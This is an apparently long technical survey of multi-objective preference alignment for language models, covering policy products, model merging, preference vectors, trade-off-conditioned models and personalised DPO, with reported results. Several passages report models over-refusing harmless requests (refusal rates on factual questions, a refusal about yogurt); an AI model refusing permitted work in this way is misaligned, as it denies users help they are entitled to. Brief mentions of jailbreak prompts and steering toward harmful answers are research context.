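| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Product | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.355 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.355 |

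The product gives the first and third answers a weight of $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.01} = 0.084$ each, and the second a weight of $\sqrt{0.29 \times 0.29} = 0.29$. Dividing these weights by their total, 0.457, gives the probabilities in the table. The second answer becomes the most probable, although it was not the most probable under either policy. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference model, policy 1 corresponds to rewards of 0.42, 0.34 and 0, and policy 2 to the same rewards in reverse. The second answer therefore has the highest average reward, 0.34, compared with 0.21 for the others.

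Choosing a policy at random keeps both points of view, each in half of the replies. The product instead favours answers to which both policies give a reasonably high probability, so it offers little compromise when no such answer exists. If each policy gave its own top answer 98% and the other two answers 1% each, the product would give the second answer only 5% and split the rest evenly between the two top answers.

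The product also lets a strong preference under one objective override a mild opposing preference under the other. In the carpet example, the solvent answer is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on safety. With $\beta = 0.1$, a helpfulness policy would nearly always recommend the solvent and a safety policy almost never would. Their product at equal shares recommends it 0.7% of the time, exactly the same rate as MODPO's optimum. Choosing between the two policies at random would recommend it half the time.

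The condition on $\beta$ matters in practice. If one model used $\beta = 0.1$ and the other $\beta = 0.5$, combining them in equal shares would produce the optimum for a trade-off vector of about (0.83, 0.17), because reward differences affect the first policy five times as strongly. Real DPO models also fall short of their optima. Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting loss, and this bound grows in proportion to the largest error in any policy's log-probabilities and exponentially with the policies' KL divergence from the reference model.

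### From whole answers to tokens

Computing the product over whole answers would require summing over every possible answer, which DPO was designed to avoid. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding (MOD) instead combines the models' predictions one token at a time. Each model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then exponentiates and rescales the scores to get probabilities. Multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to its weight in $w$, is therefore equivalent to averaging their logits with those weights.

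This shortcut only approximates the product over whole answers. Suppose two policies each begin half of their answers with "blot" and half with "apply". They finish identically after "blot", but after "apply" one recommends solvent 99% of the time and the other recommends soap 99% of the time. The product over whole answers begins with "apply" only 17% of the time, because that opening usually leads to an answer that is very unlikely under one of the policies. The token-by-token product gives the two openings equal probability because it uses only the probabilities of the next word.

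MOD also has to keep every model in memory and run all of them for each token. Merging the parameters needs only one network.

### Why averaging parameters can work

Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model only a little. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting point, $z(\theta)$ the logits and $J$ the matrix of their derivatives at $\theta_0$. For small changes,

$$z(\theta_w) \;\approx\; z(\theta_0) + J\sum_i w_i(\theta_i-\theta_0) \;\approx\; \sum_i w_i\,z(\theta_i)$$

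Averaging the parameters thus approximately averages the logits, which in turn approximates the product of the policies. The error in the first approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance from the starting point. Shi and colleagues point out that this error vanishes if training changes only the final linear layer. Rame and colleagues show that merging approximates averaging the models' predictions when their parameters stay close, and note that it does not work for networks trained from scratch.

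Merging can fail when the models' parameters are far apart, because very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, attention layers compare tokens using the product of two matrices. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the product unchanged, but averaging the original matrices with the reversed ones gives zero, so the merged layer can no longer compare tokens. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that merging is not guaranteed to work in general. They also prove that, under the KL penalty, sometimes no average of the separately trained parameters gives the optimal policy. Fine-tuning from the same starting model makes a full sign reversal unlikely, but it does not rule out smaller mismatches.

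Merging can go wrong even without such mismatches. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, describe a model with two parameters and the rewards

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The separate optima are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and their midpoint is (2, 0). The average reward is highest at (2, −0.6), because the second reward is four times as sensitive to $y$ as the first. The average reward is −3.5 at the midpoint and −2.6 at its optimum.

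Much of this loss comes from using the trade-off vector as the merging coefficients. Moving 71% of the way from the first model to the second, instead of halfway, raises the average reward to −2.86. Rame and colleagues allow for this by trying several sets of coefficients and keeping the set that scores best on held-out examples.

Xie and colleagues instead train each model on a mixture of the rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other, and then merge the models. In the example this gives (2, −0.58), almost exactly the optimum, and the method also did better than merging single-objective models in their experiments on language models. The improvement depends on the desired trade-off being close to those used in training. To recover a pure preference for $r_1$ from the two mixtures, their formula would use coefficients of 3 and −2, which give (1, 0.06), while the optimum is (1, 1). *Mixture-Trained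 Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, training each model on a mixture of data weighted towards its own domain so that the parameter changes are compatible.

### Early evidence from reinforcement learning

Rame and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B to summarise text, one with a reward model for completeness and the other with a reward model for factual accuracy, then merged them in different proportions. The merged models scored higher on both rewards than a straight line between the two specialists would predict. Their trade-off front was also close to that of models trained separately for each trade-off. The area between the front and an ideal point, where smaller is better, was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts. Merging needed two training runs, while separate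 training needed one for every point on the front.

Rame and colleagues compared merging parameters with averaging predictions in an image-captioning experiment. Averaging predictions took twice as much compute to generate each caption, but it did better, as we would expect from the approximation above.

Models that merge smoothly on one measure may not do so on others. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an attempt to restore a reward model's general visual understanding by merging it with the model it came from. The merged models predicted image preferences better than a straight line between the two original models' scores would suggest, though not as well as the unmerged reward model, and their visual understanding did not improve at all. Developers who merge models for helpfulness and harmlessness therefore also need to test abilities that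 neither objective measured.

### Personalized Soups

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used merging to serve different users. It defined three dimensions, each with two opposite preferences: answers for a schoolchild or a PhD student, concise or informative answers, and a friendly or unfriendly style. An imaginary user picks one preference from each dimension, which gives eight combinations.

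To build the dataset, the researchers took 10,000 instructions and generated answers with the 30-billion-parameter model Tulu-30B. They then asked GPT-4 which answer better fitted each preference. Using reward models and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, they trained six versions of the smaller Tulu-7B, one per preference. For each user, they merged the three models that matched that user's preferences.

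The main comparison was with a single model that received the three preferences in its prompt and trained on all eight combinations. For each combination, GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 50 prompts on the three dimensions, and the answer that won on more dimensions won the comparison. In a further evaluation, 24 crowdworkers made 30 comparisons per combination for each pair of methods. The table gives each method's average win rate against the others, excluding ties.

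| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Prompted multi-objective model | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Imitation of preferred answers | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Preferences in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Original Tulu-7B | 44.0% | 42.4% |

In these averages, GPT-4 ranked merging first, but people ranked the prompted model first. In direct comparisons between the two, GPT-4 preferred merging 174 times and the prompted model 154 times, while people preferred merging 67 times and the prompted model 86 times. Neither result is decisive, because both are less than two standard errors from an even split. Some of the averages for human judges also disagree with the paper's detailed counts. The counts give 57.5% for imitation of preferred answers, 57.2% for the prompted model and 54.2% for merging, so merging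 still trails the prompted model, but imitation moves from third place to first. The researchers also used the 50 evaluation prompts to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, so none of the win rates comes from entirely new prompts.

Merging had a clearer advantage when Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic. They trained only two new models for merging but had to retrain the prompted model on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59% of comparisons that were not ties.

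These experiments are a better test of whether preferences can be combined than of whether conflicts between them can be resolved. No user asked for an answer that was both concise and informative, so the researchers never merged models trained for opposite ends of the same dimension. The crowdworkers also judged answers by preferences the researchers had assigned, not by their own.

### What happens when objectives are directly opposed

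If one objective's reward is the exact negative of the other's, the two policies are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Their equally weighted geometric mean is the reference model, because the exponentials cancel. Averaging parameters gives the same result if training moved the two models equally far in opposite directions. The merged model is then correct for this trade-off, but it is the same as the model before training.

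Rame and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained models to locate objects in images. Specialising in small objects worsened performance on large ones, and averaging the specialists equally only recovered the starting model's accuracy. Training a single model on the combined rewards did no better, so merging was not the cause.

Experiments on BeaverTails show the same pattern with DPO. When Li and colleagues raised the share of conflicting pairs to 90%, the front from DPO soups fell almost to the performance of the model before preference training, for both Alpaca-7B and a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B. Training on conflicting pairs makes each specialist favour the answer that the other rejects. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that uniform averaging assumes every model contributes constructively to the result.

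Conflict in the data does not explain all of merging's disadvantage. Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO still beat DPO soups when both were trained on the same data. Shi and colleagues also trained DPO specialists on BeaverTails and found that mixing these specialists' predictions generally beat merging their parameters. MODPO did slightly better than both, unlike in the tests by Li and colleagues. In a separate test with three objectives and models trained by PPO, mixing predictions gave a 12.8% higher overall reward than merging parameters.

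The gap was widest when Shi and colleagues used negative coefficients to reverse an objective. With coefficients of 5 for helpfulness and −4 for harmlessness, the merged model repeated a single word, while mixing predictions still produced fluent but harmful text. Such large coefficients take the merged parameters far beyond those of any trained model, where there is little reason to expect the linear approximation to hold.

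### Adding preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, make deliberate use of opposed models. For each objective they train one DPO model on the ordinary labels and another with every label reversed. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a preference vector, $\phi$. They then add the vectors to the starting model, each scaled by an adjustable coefficient:

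$$\theta = \theta_0 + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

The coefficients need not sum to one, as the entries of a trade-off vector must, so strengthening one objective does not automatically weaken the other. Liang and colleagues set both coefficients to 1 by default.

Their measurements also test the linear approximation. Reversing every label reverses the reward, so models trained on the original and reversed labels should have exactly opposite parameter changes, with a cosine similarity of −1. The measured similarities ranged from −0.47 to −0.71 across three language models. If the two changes are equally large, averaging the two models would give a model 38% to 52% as far from the starting point as either of them, whereas the exact product would be the starting model itself. However, distance in parameters is only a rough guide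 to behaviour, and some of the remaining change may be common to any DPO training, such as making both answers in a pair less probable.

The next table compares preference vectors with rewarded soups on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored the answers, and the refusal rate is for harmless factual questions.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless | Refusals | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors (DPO) | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
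| Rewarded soups (PPO) | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% | 31 hours |

Human judges who ranked answers from four methods agreed with this ordering. Preference vectors had a win rate of 78% for helpfulness, compared with 38% for rewarded soups. For harmlessness, the rates were 52% and 59%, respectively.

The comparison changes both the merging formula and the training algorithm. When Liang and colleagues used PPO instead of DPO to train the models behind the preference vectors, the merged Llama model refused 70% of the harmless questions. Much of the low refusal rate therefore comes from DPO. DPO also gave more repeatable vectors. Across three random seeds, the helpfulness vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO.

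Using the reversed models gave better results than adding only the two ordinary DPO changes. On Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model's score rose from 1.45 to 2.00 for helpfulness and from 1.27 to 3.25 for harmlessness. But subtracting the reversed model also makes each vector 1.7 to 1.85 times as long at the measured angles, again assuming equally large changes. Some of the gain may come from the bigger step, which has much the same effect as lowering $\beta$.

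Adding more vectors causes some interference. With vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.39 and 3.59 on those objectives. After Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and for psychologically supportive answers, the scores fell to 1.01 and 2.67. The model with all four vectors still scored higher than the starting model on every objective.

### Learning the mixture from a user's choices

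The formulas so far assume that the right coefficients are already known. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) learns them from a new user's comparisons. It first trains a set of specialist policies with a loss like DPO's, then averages their logits as MOD does, but with the coefficients that best predict which answers the user prefers. Since the specialists are fixed, fitting these coefficients is an ordinary logistic regression with one coefficient per specialist.

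The theory assumes that rewards are linear functions of the features the reference model computes from the text. Under this assumption, and one about how much of the preceding text matters, the optimal policy for any reward adds a linear function of those features to the reference model's logits. Let $\psi$ be the features, $\nu_w$ the vector that defines this function for the user's combined reward, and $\nu_k$ the vector for specialist $k$. For a mixture with coefficients $\lambda_k$ and a scale $\beta'$ of at least $\beta\sum_k|\lambda_k|$, the divergence from the user's optimal policy satisfies

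$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w^*}\|\psi\| + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\|\psi\|\Big)\,\Big\|\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,\nu_w - \sum_k\lambda_k\,\nu_k\Big\|$$

The last factor measures how closely a combination of the specialists' vectors can match $\nu_w$. If the match is exact, the bound is zero and the mixture is the user's optimal policy. The coefficients that achieve this are not generally the entries of $w$, because the value of the next token depends on what can follow it, as in the "blot" and "apply" example.

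A second, weaker bound covers the loss in reward. It includes the error above, a term for any mismatch between the user's trade-off vector and the relative sizes of the coefficients, and a penalty for negative coefficients. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this bound does not fall to zero even when the specialists can reproduce the user's policy. The theory also concerns the network's final layer, while the models in the experiments have adapters in all their intermediate layers.

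The experiments used Gemma 3 models with up to 4 billion parameters and simulated five users for each of three tasks. Compared with a model trained by RLHF for each user, the method achieved on average 83% of the performance on UltraFeedback, 88% on writing prompts for an image generator and 72% on sleep coaching. It also beat Personalized Soups with tuned merging coefficients, which is further evidence that combining predictions works better than combining parameters.

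Performance also dropped sharply with fewer than 7 specialists on UltraFeedback, 5 on image prompts and 13 on sleep coaching. UltraFeedback scores answers on only four qualities, so four specialists would be enough if every user's reward were a combination of those qualities and the mixing were exact. But the simulated users on that task were public reward models that the specialists had never trained on, and those models' scores may well have depended on other qualities.

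## Can one model be told at run time which trade-off to make?

Conditioning trains a single model directly on intermediate trade-offs, whereas merging produces them by combining models that were each trained on one objective. The conditioned model receives the trade-off vector $w$ along with the prompt, both during training and in use, so a new trade-off requires only a new $w$.

For any fixed $w$, the ideal result is the optimal policy for the combined reward. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by training a separate MODPO model for each $w$, whereas a conditioned model has to learn the optimal policies for every $w$ with one set of parameters.

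### One training step

A typical step goes as follows:

1. Draw a trade-off vector at random.
2. Encode it as text, special tokens or learned vectors, and place it before the prompt.
3. Compute a loss for that vector. Some methods use $w$ to add up the objectives' losses, and others use it to decide which of two answers counts as preferred.
4. Update the shared parameters, then start again with another vector.

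The random draw usually comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that sum to one. When its concentration parameter $\alpha$ is 1, all vectors are equally likely. Lower values favour vectors that give one objective nearly all the weight, and higher values favour roughly equal weights.

Even the optimal policy can change its answer to a single prompt sharply over a small range of $w$, rather than in proportion to it. In the carpet example, the solvent answer is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on safety, so its combined advantage is $3w_{\text{help}} - 2$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability, the optimal policy recommends the solvent 0.7% of the time at $w_{\text{help}} = 0.5$, 12% at 0.6, 73% at 0.7 and 98% at 0.8. A gradual change can appear only in averages over prompts, because the sharp change happens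 at different weights for different prompts.

Researchers test a control by sweeping $w$ across a grid, often of 11 values, and averaging the scores over many prompts. Hypervolume alone cannot show that the control works, because it ignores which $w$ produced which point. It would stay the same if the settings for "helpful" and "harmless" were swapped.

### Target scores in the prompt

An early design requests scores instead of a trade-off. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, used special tokens that ask for, say, a helpfulness score of 5 out of 5. The user can leave any objective unspecified. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to associate the tokens with answers that received those scores. A DPO stage then compares pairs of answers under a given request, using the reward

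$$R=\sum_i \omega_i\,g_i,\qquad g_i=\begin{cases}-\lambda_i\,|p_i-c_i| & \text{if the prompt requests score } c_i\\ p_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_i$ is the answer's actual score on objective $i$, $\omega_i$ is that objective's weight, and $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty for missing the request. The answer with the higher $R$ is the preferred one in an ordinary DPO loss, and the prompt includes the request.

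Suppose one answer scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for honesty, and another scores 3 and 4. Both objectives count equally, and $\lambda = 1$. If the user requests a helpfulness of 5, the first answer wins by 1.5 to 1. If the user requests 3, the second wins by 2 to 0.5, as the first loses points for being more helpful than requested.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 114,000 examples in the first stage and 120,000 preference pairs in the second. The helpfulness and honesty scores came from GPT-4. For harmlessness, they combined an existing dataset with 3,000 new harmful instructions, each with a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards.

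They then tested how far the tokens controlled each quality. The first stage alone gave some control. Ordinary DPO made the model more harmless but left the tokens with little control, while the conditioned DPO stage improved the scores and kept the control. The table shows GPT-4's ratings out of ten for different requests. Curry-DPO is a baseline that trains on the objectives one after another.

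| Model or request | Helpful | Honest | Harmless | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Request: helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Request: honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Request: harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

Guo and colleagues report an average of 7.69 for their method, but this takes the helpfulness score from the first request, the honesty score from the second and the harmlessness score from the third. To achieve this average in use, someone would have to know which kind of question was coming and set the token to match. No single request gives a higher average than Curry-DPO. The tokens clearly move the model along a trade-off, but the table is weaker evidence that they remove the trade-off.

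Users can also combine requests. When the researchers set helpfulness and honesty to 5 and asked how to hide money from the police, the model suggested offshore accounts and shell companies. When they also set harmlessness to 5, it called this illegal and offered advice on legal tax planning instead.

### Training once for the whole front

Score tokens come in a few fixed values, whereas a trade-off vector can vary continuously. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *HyperDPO*, a preprint from October 2024, made the network itself depend on such a vector. They revised the method in 2025 as COS-DPO, short for "conditioned one-shot". Its loss averages the weighted DPO losses over random trade-offs:

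$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,w);\mathcal{D}_i\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside the brackets is loss weighting, applied to a model that receives $w$. A perfectly trained COS-DPO model would therefore match the separate models from loss weighting, not those from MODPO, and would be just as insensitive to strong preferences. HyperDPO's loss also included a penalty to encourage the model to explore more of the front. COS-DPO makes this penalty optional.

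Ren and colleagues give a language model the continuous vector $w$ through eight learned vectors placed before the prompt. Small networks turn $w$ into a mask, a grid of numbers that multiplies the entries of these vectors. The rest of the architecture stays the same.

COS-DPO was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of 83,400 prompts, each with two answers and separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the hypervolume of 11 trade-offs and the total training time. Loss weighting needed a new model for each trade-off.

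| Method | GPT-2 | Alpaca-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 0.177 (4.2 hours) | 0.169 (26.2 hours) |
| DPO soups | 0.184 (0.8 hours) | 0.143 (4.8 hours) |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 (0.4 hours) | 0.169 (2.4 hours) |

On the larger model, COS-DPO matched loss weighting in one eleventh of the time, as expected if a conditioned run takes about as long as an ordinary one. The scores measure how well each model's implicit reward predicts held-out preference labels, not whether the answers it writes become more helpful or more harmless as $w$ changes. COS-DPO also did best in the five-objective test on web search results, with a hypervolume of 0.0020 compared with 0.0016 for loss weighting.

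COS-DPO offers a second control, over how far the model departs from the reference model. The data determine the best implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so multiplying $\beta$ by $c$ must divide the log-ratio by $c$. Up to a constant,

$$\log\pi_{c\beta}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{c}\Big)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{c}\log\pi_\beta$$

If training made one answer 100 times as likely relative to another, doubling $\beta$ would reduce the factor to 10. This requires no retraining, but the reference model has to run alongside the trained one. For text, applying the formula one token at a time is only an approximation, for the same reason as in multi-objective decoding. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this control on the search-ranking task, where the model scores whole items, so no such approximation is needed.

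### Drawing fresh answers during training

COS-DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, all written without any trade-off in mind. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, in which the model writes new answers for each trade-off as it trains.

Each training step draws the weights $w$, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them before the prompt, for example as a helpfulness of 0.8 and a harmlessness of 0.2. The current model produces two answers. A reward model for each objective scores both without $w$ as input, and the answer with the higher combined score, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, becomes the preferred one. The update uses the ordinary DPO loss, with $w$ as part of the prompt.

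Unlike loss weighting, MO-ODPO ranks answers by their combined reward, so a large safety gap can outweigh a small helpfulness gap. But it discards the size of the combined gap once it has picked the winner. In the carpet example, the label flips at $w_{\text{help}} = 2/3$, and the solvent answer gets the same losing label at 0.66 as at 0.1.

The experiments used two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on two tasks: dialogue, with helpfulness and harmlessness as objectives, and summarisation, with quality and consistency with the source as objectives. In the 11-point sweep, the average scores were evenly spaced along the front, which is good evidence that the control works. The front was better than those from rewarded soups, from a prompted model trained by reinforcement learning, and from Rewards-in-Context, which puts expected reward values in the prompt.

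The exception was a soup of models trained separately with online DPO. The separate models reached the highest scores on each single objective, and the merged models covered a very wide front, but Gupta and colleagues found that MO-ODPO offered better compromises between the objectives. They also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare answers at the settings (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), because a model can learn to exploit the reward models used to train it. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3% to 15% higher than the baselines'.

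The control took time to appear on summarisation, where the 11 points were bunched together after one pass through the data and spread out with further training. Lee and colleagues later tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B with several learning rates and values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but the points were still bunched after four passes. They suggest that the method depends on how steerable the model is beforehand, because changing $w$ cannot change the label if the model's answers do not already differ on both objectives.

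That explanation fits poorly with another of their measurements. On the same dialogue data, the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models scored the same answer higher in only 26% of pairs, so changing $w$ could have reversed most of the labels. The smaller number of trainable parameters may matter more, since Lee and colleagues trained only a low-rank adapter and Gupta and colleagues trained the full model.

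### Which trade-offs should training draw?

The control can fail if $w$ is drawn from an unsuitable distribution. In Gupta and colleagues' dialogue task, drawing mostly extreme vectors produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarisation, drawing mostly balanced vectors made the answers cluster around a single trade-off. Gupta and colleagues found by trial that the best value of $\alpha$ was 1.0 for dialogue and 0.7 for summarisation.

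In October 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed finding the difficult trade-offs automatically during training. Let $J_w(\theta)$ be the model's average combined reward when it receives $w$. Training usually maximises the expectation of $J_w$ over a fixed distribution of $w$, which can neglect a small region of trade-offs. Suppose one model scores 1.0 on 90% of the vectors and 0.5 on the rest, while another scores 1.2 and 0.3. The second has the higher average, 1.11 against 0.95, but does much worse on the remaining 10%.

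Their method, MAESTRO, sets the model against an adversary that chooses the distribution:

$$\max_\theta\;\min_\alpha\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{Dirichlet}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ has a separate entry for each objective. In each round, the model answers eight prompts with randomly drawn vectors, and the adversary adjusts $\alpha$ to make low-scoring vectors more common. The model then trains on 64 prompts with vectors drawn from the new distribution. Lee and colleagues limit how concentrated the distribution can become, because an adversary that picked only the worst vector would keep switching vectors as the model improved.

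If one model could reach the optimum for every vector, the adversary would be unnecessary, because any distribution that covers all the vectors would have that model as its solution. The choice of distribution matters when parameters or training time are limited and improving the model on one trade-off makes it worse on another.

A low score does not always mean that the model has more to learn, though. In the earlier table of imaginary models, the best possible score is 8.3 at (0.9, 0.1) and at (0.1, 0.9), but 7.0 at (0.5, 0.5). The adversary would favour (0.5, 0.5) even if the model already made the best choice for every vector. Measuring the shortfall from the best possible score would avoid this, but finding that score would require training a separate model for each vector.

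Lee and colleagues compared methods on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives each method's combined reward at the trade-off where it performed worst, averaged over five runs. Panacea, another single-model method, draws $w$ from a fixed distribution and feeds it into the network's adapters.

| Method | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good and faithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |
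| Bone Soups | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
| Panacea | 0.32 | 0.20 | −0.62 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.29 | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.24 |

MAESTRO was far ahead on both dialogue tasks. Its hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.6, compared with 9.5 for Bone Soups, the next best. On summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups had nearly equal hypervolumes, and three methods had a better worst case than MAESTRO.

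These methods differ in much more than how they choose trade-offs. A more direct test of MAESTRO's adversary replaced it with one of three fixed distributions and kept the rest of the training the same. The adversary helped modestly when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and considerably more when they were humour and helpfulness. The fixed distribution that worked best on the first pair was the worst on the second, which supports adapting the distribution. However, MAESTRO trains with PPO, so these results do not establish that an adversary would help COS-DPO or MO-ODPO as much.

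### Training, storage and running costs

The next table compares the resources needed to cover 11 trade-offs between two objectives. The GPU hours come from Lee and colleagues' experiments with reinforcement learning.

| Approach | Training runs | Models to store | To use a new trade-off | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per trade-off | 11 | 11 | Train another model | 101.9 |
| Merging (rewarded soups) | 2 | 2 | Merge the parameters again | 18.5 |
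| Conditioning (MAESTRO) | 1 | 1 | Change the prompt | 9.0 |

How much training a conditioned model saves over merging depends on how long it has to train. Gupta and colleagues trained MO-ODPO for two passes through the data and each of the two specialists for one, so the total training time was the same. MO-ODPO also has to generate and score answers throughout training, which COS-DPO avoids.

Conditioning has a clearer advantage once many people use the model. One network can handle requests with different trade-offs if each includes a few extra tokens. With merging, a service has to build new parameters for each trade-off or keep many merged copies.

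### Limits of the control

A conditioned model may perform worse at the extremes than a model trained on only one objective. Drawing more extreme vectors helps only partly. When Ren and colleagues did this by lowering $\alpha$ in a search-ranking test, the front widened but its hypervolume fell slightly, which they attribute to less thorough training across the range. On the language models, a wider front did not necessarily come with a lower hypervolume.

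The control can also change how a model answers more than what it says. Lee and colleagues asked MAESTRO which animals one can hunt for fun. With all the emphasis on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal emphasis, it gave much the same list and added a reminder about licences and local laws. With all the emphasis on harmlessness, it refused to answer. In an example from Gupta and colleagues about using a fake identity to get a job at a bank, MO-ODPO explained the risks at a helpfulness of 0.8 and refused more briefly at 0.2. It did not assist with the fraud at either setting, which may be the right behaviour, so the control mostly changed how it declined.

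Whether a change counts as substantive depends on the reward models. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the humour score favoured brief, casual replies, so a model could raise its score by writing less. On one dialogue dataset, models set to favour harmlessness refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded such refusals, while a separate one penalised them. MAESTRO still had the best Pareto front under the separate reward models, but Rewards-in-Context did much worse than it had under the training ones.

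Developers normally have to choose the objectives before training. Lee and colleagues found a partial exception when they trained a model on harmlessness and helpfulness, then prompted it for humour and helpfulness. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model's, so it had learned something general about following the proportions stated in a prompt. But changing the setting at run time has little effect when there is little trade-off between the objectives. With one pair of summary objectives, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every setting, and even separately trained models differed only slightly.

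Users have to know what to ask for. Most people have never expressed their tastes as proportions, though they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. A helpfulness weight of 0.7 has no fixed meaning, because its effect depends on the scale of the reward models, as in MODPO. Target scores are easier to understand, but a user may request a combination that no answer can achieve. Developers may also want to restrict the settings, because malicious users could steer a model towards harmful answers, as Guo and colleagues warn.

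## How does a model learn one person's preferences?

Suppose 60% of users want the short carpet recipe and 40% want the careful page. A model that gives everyone the same answer can satisfy at most 60% of them. A model that gives the recipe 60% of the time and the page 40% of the time, regardless of who is asking, satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% on average. A model that can distinguish the two groups can satisfy everyone.

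The same holds for rewards. If $r_u(y)$ is the reward that user $u$ assigns to an answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\max_y r_u(y)\big]\;\ge\;\max_y\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r_u(y)\big]$$

On the left-hand side, each user gets the best answer for them, and on the right-hand side, everyone gets the same answer. The left-hand side is at least as large because a policy that sees who is asking can ignore that information. *From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this result for AI agents that plan and use tools. The possible gain depends on how much people disagree. If 95% of users wanted the recipe, knowing who is asking could satisfy at most another 5%.

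A real model has to infer the user's preference, and it can get this wrong. Suppose users choose the kind of answer they like in 75% of comparisons. Acting on one comparison per user would satisfy 75% of users, acting on three would satisfy 84%, and acting on five would satisfy 90%. If users chose the kind they like in only 55% of comparisons, acting on one comparison per user would be worse than giving everyone the recipe.

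### From a user to a set of vectors

Li and colleagues introduced personalised DPO (P-DPO) in the 2024 paper that also proves the vote-share result for pooled DPO. Each comparison in the training data includes an identifier for the user who made it and, where available, text about that user. A small component called the user model turns these into a user embedding, a set of vectors that the language model receives along with the prompt.

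P-DPO represents the user's description with the vectors that a language model already produces for every token it reads, so the text requires no new component. However, these vectors contain only the information that somebody has written down.

The identifier can capture the rest. Each user has an entry in a table of vectors. These mean nothing at first, but training adjusts them until they help the model predict that user's choices. One label reveals little, but the same vectors are used for all of a user's comparisons, so they tend to pick up recurring patterns, such as a preference for short answers.

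Li and colleagues tried two designs for the table. In the first, every user has an individual offset from a generic embedding:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

In the second, every user is a mixture of $K$ shared components:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{uk}\,v_k$$

The shared components need far less storage than separate offsets for each user. Llama-3-8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so an embedding as long as ten tokens has 40,960. Separate offsets for 1,500 users take about 61 million numbers, while ten shared components and their coefficients take about 425,000. The mixture also suits users who have made few choices, because training estimates only ten coefficients for each of them. However, it fits a user poorly when no combination of the shared components resembles their tastes.

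The model places the user embedding before the vectors for the prompt, a technique called soft prompting. The user embedding works like a written instruction, except that its vectors need not correspond to any words.

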